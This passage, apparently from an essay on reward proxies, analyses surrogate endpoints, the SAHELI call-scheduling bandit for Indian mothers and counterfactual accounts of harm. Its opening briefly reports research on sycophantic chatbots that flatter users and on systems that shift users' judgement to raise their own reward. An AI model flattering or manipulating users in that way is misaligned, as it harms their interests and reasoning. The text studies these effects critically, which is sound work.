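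There is much less evidence of harm. In the trial that varied warmth directly, people's emotional and social health did not measurably worsen over four weeks. The most direct support comes from the sycophancy research that Denton and colleagues cite, in which flattering models left people less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict or repair the relationship. Those changes are important, but they don't show a year-long decline in well-being, and the year-long data on Character.AI can't separate cause from effect.

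Some of the harms on the list would occur even if the reward for good answers were perfectly far-sighted. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise gradually eroded as they used AI. Doctors who stop practising a skill may lose it even if the system that replaces them learned only from correct diagnoses, not from anyone's approval. In that case the cause is reliance on the tool, and changing when raters give their verdict would not remove it.

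A direct test of whether short-horizon training causes lasting harm would train one copy of a model on immediate ratings and another on ratings collected months later, then randomly assign people to use one or the other for a year. None of the studies described here did this, so the premise is plausible but largely untested. There is good support for the weaker claim that immediate approval is a poor measure of lasting benefit.

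Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, using outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals. They acknowledge that the credit-assignment problem is a practical obstacle. If someone is happier in June, it is very hard to tell which of several hundred replies since January should be rewarded.

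The work of Carroll and colleagues implies a further problem with measuring regret in June. By then she has spent months talking with the system that her answer will reward, and those conversations may have changed her judgement. A longer horizon captures delayed harms, but it also gives the system more time to change her and more to gain from doing so. Objective outcomes, such as whether she passed her exam, are harder to influence in this way, but they cover only part of her welfare.

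Letting users choose a role for the chatbot may help. In a scheme Anderson and colleagues describe, a user can ask for a concierge that does what she says, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. If she picks the coach, she has consented to some influence before it begins. But consent can change too. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Anderson and colleagues would let the user overrule the coach, so Alice would get the burger.

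## Testing whether a higher reward brings better outcomes

A developer who judged a chatbot by how its users' lives had gone a year later would wait a year for each result. Medical researchers face a similar delay when they test whether a drug saves lives, so they often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call the quick measure a surrogate endpoint and the result that matters to patients the target outcome. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that between 20 and 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. A reward such as weeks of listening is also a surrogate, and it can fail in the same ways.

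### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

People whose hearts produce extra, early beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but they did not know whether suppressing them prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose extra beats were suppressed to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already shown the desired change in the proxy, the extra beats.

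Two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. In the final count reported by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators stopped that part of the trial early.

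Extra heartbeats were correlated with sudden death, and the drugs affected those heartbeats, but these two facts did not show that the drugs saved lives.

### What a valid proxy has to do

A treatment can improve a proxy and still make the outcome worse, even when a better proxy goes with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that it can occur even when the proxy and the outcome are perfectly correlated.

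Suppose a programme plays recorded health advice to new mothers over the phone and wants them to take calcium tablets. To get more of them to listen, it tries sending reminders and, separately, replacing some of the advice with songs.

| Policy | Mothers who listen | Listeners who take calcium | Others who take calcium | All who take calcium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
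| With reminders | 60% | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| With songs | 60% | 35% | 20% | 29% |

Listening rises by the same amount under both new policies, and listeners are always more likely than other mothers to take calcium. But the songs lower the share of mothers who take calcium.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that separates the two cases. As *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) states it, once we know the value of the surrogate S, the treatment T should tell us nothing more about the outcome Y:

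P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

The reminders meet this criterion because they don't change the rate at which listeners or other mothers take calcium, but the songs don't because they change the value of listening.

A weaker condition is enough to rule out the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three requirements that together guarantee a benefit on average: better values of the proxy go with better outcomes, the treatment improves the proxy, and the treatment does not worsen the outcome among people with the same value of the proxy. The songs fail only the third requirement. An operator can check the first two from listening logs and one survey of mothers under the old policy, but the third also requires outcomes under the new policy.

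Prentice's criterion concerns averages, so some individuals can be worse off even when it holds. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, it also ignores common causes. For example, a mother with more schooling may be more likely both to listen and to take calcium. If so, getting another mother to listen may do little for her.

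For these reasons, medical researchers prefer to compare effects across many trials. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* asks for two kinds of evidence: that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, and that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. Both kinds exist for blood pressure. In 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes and heart failure. But these trials tested only drugs, so according to the guideline, researchers would need more evidence before using blood pressure to judge a procedure on the kidney's nerves. Similarly, a reward that was reliable for one kind of policy may be unreliable for another.

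Surrogates are often used without evidence from randomised trials. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* counted 37 surrogates in 18 UK appraisals of cancer drugs. Evidence from randomised trials supported 11 of them, and the appraisals gave no evidence for 7.

### How SAHELI chooses whom to call

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, runs a programme called mMitra that phones pregnant women and new mothers with recorded health advice. About 90 per cent of the women live below the international poverty line, and about 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women themselves to encourage them to keep listening, but they have time for only a few hundred calls a week among many thousands of women.

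From April 2022, a system called SAHELI chose who should get a phone call. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) review the five-year project they worked on, which served more than 350,000 mothers.

SAHELI treats the problem as a restless bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler with limited coins must choose which arms to pull. In SAHELI, each woman is an arm and a health worker's call is a pull. The bandit is "restless" because a woman's situation can change whether or not anyone calls her.

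Each week a woman is in one of two states, engaging if she listened to at least one recorded message for more than 30 seconds and not engaging otherwise. The reward is 1 for each woman who is engaging and 0 for each who is not. Each woman has four probabilities of engaging next week, one for each combination of her current state and whether she receives a call.

Finding the best schedule for thousands of women at once would take too much computation, so SAHELI uses a shortcut devised by the mathematician Peter Whittle, which considers each woman separately. Suppose a subsidy were added to the reward for every week a woman isn't called. Her Whittle index is the subsidy just large enough to make leaving her alone as good as calling her. The health workers call the women with the highest indices.

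For a woman who is not engaging, the index has a simple form if we assume that calls have no effect on women who already listen:

index = γb / (1 − γ(s − r))

Here r is her chance of coming back next week without a call, b is how much a call adds to that chance, s is her chance of continuing once she listens, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose neither Asha nor Meena is listening, and γ is 0.9. Asha has a 10 per cent chance of coming back without a call and a 40 per cent chance with one. Once she is listening, she has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each week. Meena's figures are 50, 80 and 60 per cent. A call adds 30 percentage points to either woman's chance of listening next week, but Asha's index is 0.96 and Meena's is 0.30. Asha's is higher because she will probably stay away unless someone calls, and a call that works is likely to bring many weeks of listening. Meena may well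 return without a call, and if she does return she may soon stop again.

A planner that looked only one week ahead would miss this difference. In simulations from *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), such a planner sometimes did worse than one that picked women at random.

The index measures expected weeks of listening. It takes no account of whether Asha is anaemic, or of whether Meena already takes her tablets.

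### The effect on listening

Mate and colleagues tested an early version on 23,003 women over seven weeks in 2021. They randomly divided the women into three groups. In one, the bandit chose whom to call. In another, health workers called the same number of women, about 225 a week, in order of enrolment. The third group received no such calls.

The researchers counted engagement drops, the weeks of listening lost relative to each group's starting level. The group without calls lost 1,944 weeks. The bandit's group lost 622 fewer, a 32 per cent reduction (p = 0.044, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 per cent of the time). With around 1,600 calls, that is one extra week of listening for every two or three calls.

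Calling women in order of enrolment reduced the drops by 5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The bandit reduced drops by 28 per cent compared with this rule, but the p-value was 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that the bandit's calls work better than no calls is therefore stronger than the evidence that its choice of women works better than calling them in order of enrolment.

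Verma and colleagues describe a later trial that compared two ways of training SAHELI to predict each woman's four probabilities from details such as her age, education and income. In two-stage learning, engineers first make the predictions as accurate as possible and then compute the indices. In decision-focused learning, they adjust the predictions to maximise the expected listening under the resulting schedule, which they estimate from past records. The trial split 9,000 women into three equal groups. Health workers made 300 calls a week to each of two groups for six weeks and none to the third. Compared with no calls, decision-focused learning reduced engagement drops by 31 per cent and two-stage learning by 10 per cent.

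That is a large improvement in the reward, but the mothers benefit only if the extra listening helps them.

### From listening to health

Some earlier evidence suggested that the recorded messages help. Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge*, compared women who received them with women who did not. The women who received the messages did significantly better on four of 22 health practices, including giving birth in hospital, and significantly worse on two, including resting regularly during pregnancy. Anaemia was meant to be the main outcome, but too few of the women's health cards recorded it.

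That trial compared messages with no messages. SAHELI's calls instead get women who already receive the messages to listen to a little more of them. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) looked for a health benefit from this extra listening among 60,464 enrolled women. The calls increased listening by about 7 seconds a message, an increase that was clearly not due to chance. The combined survey score was higher among women who had received a call, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

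Even that result came from an analysis of only those women who were called and whose listening had risen, each paired with a similar woman from the control group. A woman may listen more because her life has become easier, which could also improve her health practices. The differences were much smaller when the researchers included all the women who were called and answered the survey.

The team then ran a new study with 34,453 women, reported in *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025). The team randomly split each of three monthly cohorts into two halves with similar listening habits and stages of pregnancy. Health workers called women in one half only.

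SAHELI picks women who are likely to listen more if called, so comparing them with the average woman in the control half would be unfair. The researchers therefore also ran the algorithm on the control half and recorded whom it would have chosen, without calling them. This gave two lists of 4,495 women, chosen in the same way. The team later surveyed women from both lists who had given birth since their selection, using interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in.

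| Stage | Called group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the algorithm | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the health worker's call | 3,469 | No call made |
| Gave birth after selection | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

Finally, the researchers paired women from the two groups who had almost the same Whittle index. They highlight three results, all from the first two cohorts:

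| Survey question | Control group | Called group | Reported improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 28% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 22% | 0.098 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 9% | 0.008 |

The improvements are relative, so the 28 per cent for calcium is a difference of about 6 percentage points. (The two percentages in the table give a relative improvement of 25 per cent.) The standard errors imply that the true difference could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 12 points. Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three results as statistically significant, but the iron result is not significant at the usual threshold.

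### What the birth-weight question measured

The researchers present the third result as evidence that more mothers knew their baby's weight, which helps health workers follow up small babies. But when another question asked whether the mother knew the weight, 99 per cent of both groups said yes. The question behind the third result asked what the weight was, and the scoring counted only "2.5" or "more than 2.5" as correct. A mother who accurately reported a weight of 2.3 kilograms would therefore have scored zero, even though her baby met the standard definition of low birth weight, which is below 2.5 kilograms.

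The question measured the share of mothers who reported a baby of at least 2.5 kilograms. If the calls really raised that share by 7 percentage points, that would be more important than better knowledge, because it concerns the babies' health. It would also be a surprisingly large effect for one phone call late in pregnancy and a little more listening. The mothers' reports may be wrong, or the two groups may have differed from the start.

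### Weaknesses of the comparison

The survey had 23 questions. If the calls had no effect on any of the answers and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one result reaching p < 0.05 would be 69 per cent. The chance of at least one result as strong as the one for birth weight would be about one in six. The usual correction for testing 23 questions lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and none of the results meets it.

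The highlighted results also leave out the third cohort, which made up more than a third of the women and showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that women in this cohort already listened more, so extra listening may have taught them little. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

A more serious problem is that the called group includes only women who answered the health worker's call, while the control group still contains women who would not have answered. Such women may be harder to reach with any health advice. Dasgupta and colleagues argue correctly that including women who did not answer in the called group would dilute the effect, but leaving them out may make the two groups less comparable.

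The counts in the first table allow a rough estimate of this bias. Since the two lists were alike, the control group should contain about 1,496 women who would have answered a call and had since given birth, and about 701 of them would have answered the survey. The other 149 or so of the 850 surveyed controls, or 18 per cent, would not have answered a call. If these women took calcium half as often as the other controls, the difference due to the calls would be about 4 percentage points instead of 6, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Pairing women by their Whittle index may not remove this bias, because the index predicts how a woman's listening will change and does not record whether she answered the call.

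More than half of the women in each group did not complete the survey, and the answers of those who did were self-reported. In the earlier trial of the messages, Murthy and colleagues found that 67 per cent of women said they had taken calcium during pregnancy, but none of their health cards mentioned it. The cards may have been incomplete. *The Elusive Path Toward Measuring Health Outcomes* (Mechael, Kaonga and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 24 per cent of the control group's cards, and 34 per cent of the other group's, had an entry for haemoglobin, which is measured in blood to detect anaemia. But a woman who has heard more advice about calcium may also be more likely to say she takes it, whether or not she does.

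### What the study supports

The simulated selection is a strength, and there is good evidence that the calls increase listening. There is weaker evidence that they also lead some women to keep taking calcium after giving birth. ARMMAN could reasonably continue the calls on this basis, since they are cheap and the tablets are useful.

The study gives less support to using listening as the reward, because a health worker who rings a mother may encourage her in ways unrelated to the recordings. In the survey, 73 per cent of the called group and 71 per cent of the control group said they heard the messages regularly, and the two groups were equally good at naming the pill that strengthens bones. If the benefit came from the conversation itself, a policy that raised listening in some other way might bring none. The study also tests only one policy against no calls, so it provides only one data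 point for the kind of comparison that medical researchers make across many trials.

It also can't show whether SAHELI calls the right women. Testing that would mean comparing SAHELI's schedule with the same number of calls to other women. Suppose a call to Asha brings 0.96 weeks of listening and a call to Lata brings 0.6, but each week of listening does twice as much for Lata's health. Calling Asha earns the higher reward, although calling Lata would do more good (0.6 × 2 = 1.2, against 0.96). Either call could still be better than no call.

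### Giving more weight to mothers at higher risk

ARMMAN's staff had a similar worry. Interviewed for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), they said that mothers at low risk have other resources and gain less from a call. ARMMAN scores each mother's risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for little education, low income and not owning the phone. The bandit was giving similar priority to mothers with very different scores.

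Jain and colleagues tried to correct this with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from examples of good decisions to a reward that would produce them. A manager gives a general instruction, in this case to move calls from mothers with scores of 0 and 1 to those with scores of 2 and 3. The software rewrites past schedules to follow the instruction, then adjusts the reward for each mother until the bandit's choices resemble the rewritten schedules.

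Jain and colleagues tested the new rewards in simulations based on records of 2,127 mothers, with 71 calls a week. Mothers with scores of 2 and 3 received more calls and listened to more messages. Because the number of calls was fixed, other mothers received fewer, and some of them listened less. (The paper lists the losing groups as 1 and 2, but it also reports gains for group 2. Judging by the instruction, it probably means 0 and 1.) Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be an acceptable trade-off because mothers at higher risk have more to gain.

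ARMMAN has found that its scores correlate strongly with health outcomes. The scores can therefore indicate which mothers are likely to do badly, but they don't show who would benefit most from another week of listening. A mother who can't afford calcium tablets may gain little from being told to take them. Checking this would require a trial that compared the two schedules and measured the mothers' health, because the simulations measured only calls and listening.

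Jain and colleagues tried setting the new rewards by hand. They assigned a reward of 0.3 for each low-risk mother whether or not she listened, so that calling her could not increase the reward, and left the rewards for high-risk mothers at 0 and 1. The bandit then concentrated its calls on some of the high-risk mothers, leaving 388 of the 597 with no chance of ever receiving one, compared with only 7 under the learned rewards.

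## What it means for a system to harm or to prevent harm

With the rewards Jain and colleagues set by hand, most high-risk mothers had no chance of a call. Whether such a schedule harms those mothers or only fails to help them depends on what harm is and on what would have happened to them otherwise.

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, according to Richens, Beard and Thompson's *Counterfactual harm* (2022). On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. "Better off" refers to welfare, so a hedonist and a desire theorist can both accept the definition and still disagree about whether an action harmed someone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same idea to AI systems by comparing a system's decision with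 a default decision.

Suppose dosing software gives a patient 10 units of insulin and her blood sugar falls dangerously low. If her nurse would otherwise have given 6 units and the patient would have been fine, the software harmed her. If the nurse would have given 12 units and made her more ill, the software benefited her, although the dose was still wrong.

### Failing to help, and the choice of baseline

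In a standard objection to the account, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Alice harmed him. Most people would say she only failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues respond by measuring harm against a specified default action. If the default is that Alice gives Bob nothing, her decision to keep the golf clubs matches the default and the harm is zero. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

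The definition therefore needs a baseline but doesn't supply one. Richens and colleagues compare this to a drug trial, where someone has to choose the comparison treatment. A doctor who withholds a standard treatment may harm the patient if the baseline is what doctors normally do. A passer-by with no duty to the patient causes no harm by leaving him untreated, because her baseline is doing nothing, though she may still deserve blame.

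Suppose a clinic replaces a nurse's rota with software that never phones Lata. Under the rota she would have had a call and taken her tablets. The software has harmed her compared with the rota, but not compared with having no calls at all. A clinic that reports only the second comparison can truthfully state that nobody is worse off, while leaving out the harm to Lata. The rota is the right baseline for judging the decision to replace it.

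### When something else would have caused the same loss

Pre-emption is harder to handle. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the account implies that Alice did not harm him. It would also imply that a video app that keeps a teenager awake until two in the morning does not harm her if a rival app would have kept her up just as late. This is a realistic possibility, since the people who left Instagram in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues spent the time on other apps.

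Richens and colleagues deal with this by separating direct harm from total harm. To find the direct harm, they hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so she steals nothing, and ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs either. Bob would still have them, so Alice directly harmed him.

Direct harm gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Direct harm holds Eve's behaviour fixed, so it counts Alice as having taken Bob's life, even though she spared him something worse once we include what Eve would have done. The causal structure is the same when Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2, but many people would say that Alice harmed him in this case. Richens and colleagues conclude that anyone asking about harm has to specify which kind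 they mean.

For the video app, whether to measure total or direct harm depends on why we are asking. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a single app needs to know how much teenagers would sleep after the restriction, which is a matter of total harm. Direct harm is more relevant to whether the company is to blame.

Some philosophers define harm without comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. As Richens and colleagues describe Elizabeth Harman's account, harming someone means causing them pain, disease, disability or death. But a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's prize surely harms her, even though she is still rich. It is also difficult to say what "causing" means without making that comparison.

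### Prevented harm and potential outcomes

Claims about prevention rely on the same kind of comparison. A system has prevented harm if a bad outcome did not occur but would have under the baseline. Suppose software flags a patient in March, a nurse phones her, and she is well in June. The clinic can't observe how she would have been without the call.

Statisticians write this with potential outcomes. Y(1) is a person's outcome with the system and Y(0) is her outcome without it, where 1 means that she does well and 0 that she does badly. Everyone belongs to one of four groups:

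| Without the system, Y(0) | With the system, Y(1) | Effect of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None: she does well either way |
| 0 | 0 | None: she does badly either way |
| 0 | 1 | Helps her |
| 1 | 0 | Harms her |

Each person either gets the system or doesn't, so nobody observes her outcome both with and without it. If she gets the system and does well, it may have helped her or made no difference, and if she does badly, it may have harmed her or made no difference.

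A randomised trial can estimate how many people do well with the system and how many do well without it. People who would do equally well either way cancel out of the difference, leaving

P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1) = share helped − share harmed

The trial therefore identifies the net effect. It can establish that the system reduced bad outcomes by 2 percentage points, but the system prevented harm to exactly 2 per cent of people only if it harmed nobody.

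### Why an unlimited trial does not identify the share harmed

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) defines the "fraction negatively affected" as the share of people whom a change harms. Suppose that in an A/B test, half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked on the old version from clicking and persuaded everyone else to click. Both possibilities produce the same data, so recruiting more users can't distinguish them.

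The data do set limits, however. Suppose a trial so large that chance plays no part finds that 90 per cent of people do well without a system and 92 per cent do well with it. Anyone the system harms must do badly with it, and only 8 per cent do, so it harms at most 8 per cent. It may also harm nobody. The share it helps is always 2 points higher than the share it harms, so it helps between 2 and 10 per cent. Here are the two extremes, for 100 people:

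| Group | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Do well either way | 90 | 82 |
| Do badly either way | 8 | 0 |
| Helped | 2 | 10 |
| Harmed | 0 | 8 |
| **Total who do well without the system** | 90 | 90 |
| **Total who do well with the system** | 92 | 92 |

In general, the bounds are

max{0, P(Y(0) = 1) − P(Y(1) = 1)} ≤ share harmed ≤ min{P(Y(0) = 1), P(Y(1) = 0)}

Doctors often describe a treatment by the number of patients they must treat to prevent one bad outcome. They calculate this number by dividing 1 by the average effect, which gives 50 in this example. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, object that this calculation overlooks what "prevent" means. If the system helps 10 per cent of people and harms 8 per cent, it prevents one bad outcome for every 10 people but also causes others. The trial is compatible with any number from 10 to 50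 people treated for each bad outcome prevented.

Information about the participants can narrow the bounds. Suppose half of them are under 65, and that the share doing well rises from 90 to 98 per cent in this half but falls from 90 to 86 per cent in the older half. The overall figures are still 90 and 92 per cent. The system harms between 0 and 2 per cent of the younger half and between 4 and 14 per cent of the older half. That is between 2 and 8 per cent of everyone, so the researchers now know that the system harms some people even though its average result is good.

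Kallus proves that bounds calculated this way are the tightest that the data allow. In this example the upper bound stays at 8 per cent, but the split is still useful. If the clinic uses the system only for younger patients, 94 per cent of people do well overall, and the system harms at most 1 per cent of the whole population. The clinic can make this improvement without knowing which individuals the system harms.

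Kallus also proves that researchers can identify the exact share of people harmed only if, for almost every type of person they can distinguish, the outcome is certain either with the system or without it. Suppose a test could pick out the 90 per cent of people who were certain to do well without the system. If all of them also did well with it, as did a fifth of the others, the overall share doing well would again be 92 per cent, and the researchers would know that the system had harmed nobody. But medical tests rarely predict outcomes with certainty.

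### What people's own choices can reveal

Mueller and Pearl narrow the bounds in another way, by combining a trial with records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. In the trial in their invented example, 49 per cent of patients with a deadly disease survive with a drug and 21 per cent without it, and these figures are the same for men and women. Outside the trial, 70 per cent of each sex choose to take the drug.

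Among men who choose for themselves, 70 per cent of those who take the drug survive, as do 70 per cent of those who don't. Out of 100 men, 70 choose the drug and 49 of them survive, while 30 avoid it and 21 of them survive. The trial shows that only 49 would survive if all 100 had to take the drug. The men who choose it already account for all 49, so the 30 who avoid it would all die if they took it. The trial also shows that 21 would survive if nobody took the drug. The men who avoid it account for all 21, so the 70 who choose it would all die without it. The drug therefore saves 49 of the men who choose it and would kill 21 men who survive by avoiding it.

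Among women, only 27 per cent of those who choose the drug survive, compared with 70 per cent of those who avoid it. The same reasoning shows that the drug saves 28 women in every 100 and harms none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take it without hesitation, while men face a serious risk that the trial alone could not reveal.

Sarvet and Stensrud reply in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that an ordinary comparison of averages reveals the same risk if researchers separate patients by the treatment they would choose. Among men who would avoid the drug, 70 per cent survive without it and none survive with it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that when researchers can validly combine the two kinds of data, a counterfactual analysis detects harm exactly when the average effect is harmful for those who would choose the treatment or for those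 who would avoid it.

This result shows that detecting harm does not require counterfactuals, but it also confirms that the extra data are valuable. Survival is 49 per cent if all the men take the drug and 70 per cent if each man makes his own choice.

Both analyses require the people in the trial to be like the people in the records. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider this very unlikely in practice. They cite an arthritis trial with two sub-studies of almost identical design. The patients still differed in important ways at the start, and results differed between the sub-studies even for patients who took the same drug.

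### The case for penalising harm

Richens and colleagues argue that decision systems should take individual harm into account. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the others. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 10 per cent of patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody. They argue that doctors would prefer treatment 1, whereas a system rewarded only for survival would rate the two equally.

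Their solution is to subtract a penalty for harm from the person's utility:

V = U − λh

Here U is the person's utility, h is the expected loss compared with the default, counting only cases where the default would have been better, and λ is the extra weight on harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

In a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the average benefit by only 2 per cent. This calculation assumes that the unexplained part of a patient's response would be the same at any dose. Researchers can't check this in a trial because they can observe each patient's outcome at only one dose at a time.

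Richens and colleagues also prove that ordinary rewards can't reliably keep a system from doing harm. An ordinary reward depends on the situation, the action and the outcome, but not on what would have happened otherwise. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. Under mild conditions, for any ordinary reward, some change in how actions affect outcomes would make the system choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. The theorem doesn't show how often such changes happen. A system that does take harm into account needs information about what would have happened otherwise.

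### The objection that more people will die

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain the drawback of penalising harm, although they say they endorse neither side. If the outcome is death and a policy optimises anything other than survival, in general "more people will die".

Suppose treatment 2 improves, so that it cures 85 per cent of patients and kills 15 per cent. It now harms 7.5 per cent, and with λ = 1 it scores 0.775, still less than treatment 1's 0.8. The system would choose treatment 1, and 50 more patients in every 1,000 would die. Dawid and Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided", give a more extreme example based on the men in Mueller and Pearl's trial. If doctors don't know which treatment a man would choose and they count harm three times as heavily as benefit, they will withhold the drug, because the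 benefit to 49 per cent of men counts for less than three times the harm to 21 per cent. Survival then falls from 49 per cent to 21 per cent.

This objection does not apply if harm only breaks ties between policies with equal survival, as in the original choice between treatments 1 and 2. When survival differs, defenders have to argue that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) argues that whether it is worse depends on the setting.

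They respond to an objection from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil about Russian roulette. A player chooses between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Gelman and Mikhaeil show that if a life saved by the safer gun counts half as much as a life saved by the other, the rule can recommend the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or demand cash bail. Without bail, 5/6 of defendants avoid rearrest, and with bail 6/7 do. If each defendant's two potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14 per cent of defendants and causes one for 12 per cent. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes by demanding bail than to the harm it prevents.

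The bail example makes the asymmetry more plausible, but it also shows that the judge's choice can depend on something she can't observe, the share of defendants for whom bail would cause a rearrest. Without the assumption of independence, the data are consistent with any share from 0 to 14 per cent. If the judge counts those harms double, bail is the better choice only if the share is below 2.4 per cent. A trial can settle the choice if she counts harms and benefits equally, because she then needs only the difference between them, but it often can't if she gives harms more weight.

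### Whether unobservable harm should matter

Sarvet and Stensrud object that no patient will ever know whether a treatment harmed her in this sense, so nobody can directly check how well a policy has done. They suggest an alternative called interventionist harm, by which a treatment harms a patient if people with the same known characteristics do worse with it on average. They also argue that this is closer to medical practice. Doctors must meet a standard of due care, and two treatments that do equally well in trials can both meet it, even if each would kill some patients whom the other would save.

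Mueller and Pearl argue that averages leave out something patients care about. In one of their examples, 10 per cent of patients die whether or not they take a drug. This could mean that the drug affects nobody's survival, or that it saves 10 per cent of patients and kills another 10 per cent. If the drug also relieves pain, Mueller and Pearl expect everyone to accept it in the first case, but in the second they expect it to frighten away patients who don't urgently need the relief.

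A critic can reply that a patient's chance of survival is 90 per cent in both cases, with or without the drug. If she cares only about surviving and being free of pain, she should take it either way. The difference matters if she minds dying from a treatment more than dying from a disease, or if doctors might learn to tell in advance whom the drug would kill. If doctors might learn this, Mueller and Pearl have a good argument for more research, because it would be worth finding a large group of people whom the drug harms. The argument is weaker as a reason to penalise harm before anyone can identify those people.

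### Treatments that rank in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different problem, which appears when there are more than two treatments. In their invented example, patients start with latent tuberculosis, an infection that is not yet active. The six possible outcomes range from death (1) to a cure without side effects (6).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average |
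|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop resistance to several drugs (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors switch treatments whenever the new one would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm. Strong antibiotics would benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with no treatment, and harm the rest. The figures are the same for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. The doctors would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the doctors would then go back to no treatment.

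The circle arises because the rule counts how many people gain or lose, but not how much. Avoiding death counts the same as avoiding side effects. Sawant and Stensrud recommend choosing the treatment with the highest expected utility instead, which can't produce a circle because each treatment gets a single score. But the ranking then depends on the utilities chosen. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

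Koch and colleagues reply that preferences that take counterfactuals into account are consistent if they apply to a person's full set of potential outcomes. They accept that preferences can be circular when people compare options only by their actual outcomes. Richens and colleagues' penalty also avoids circular preferences if every treatment has the same default, because each treatment then gets one score.

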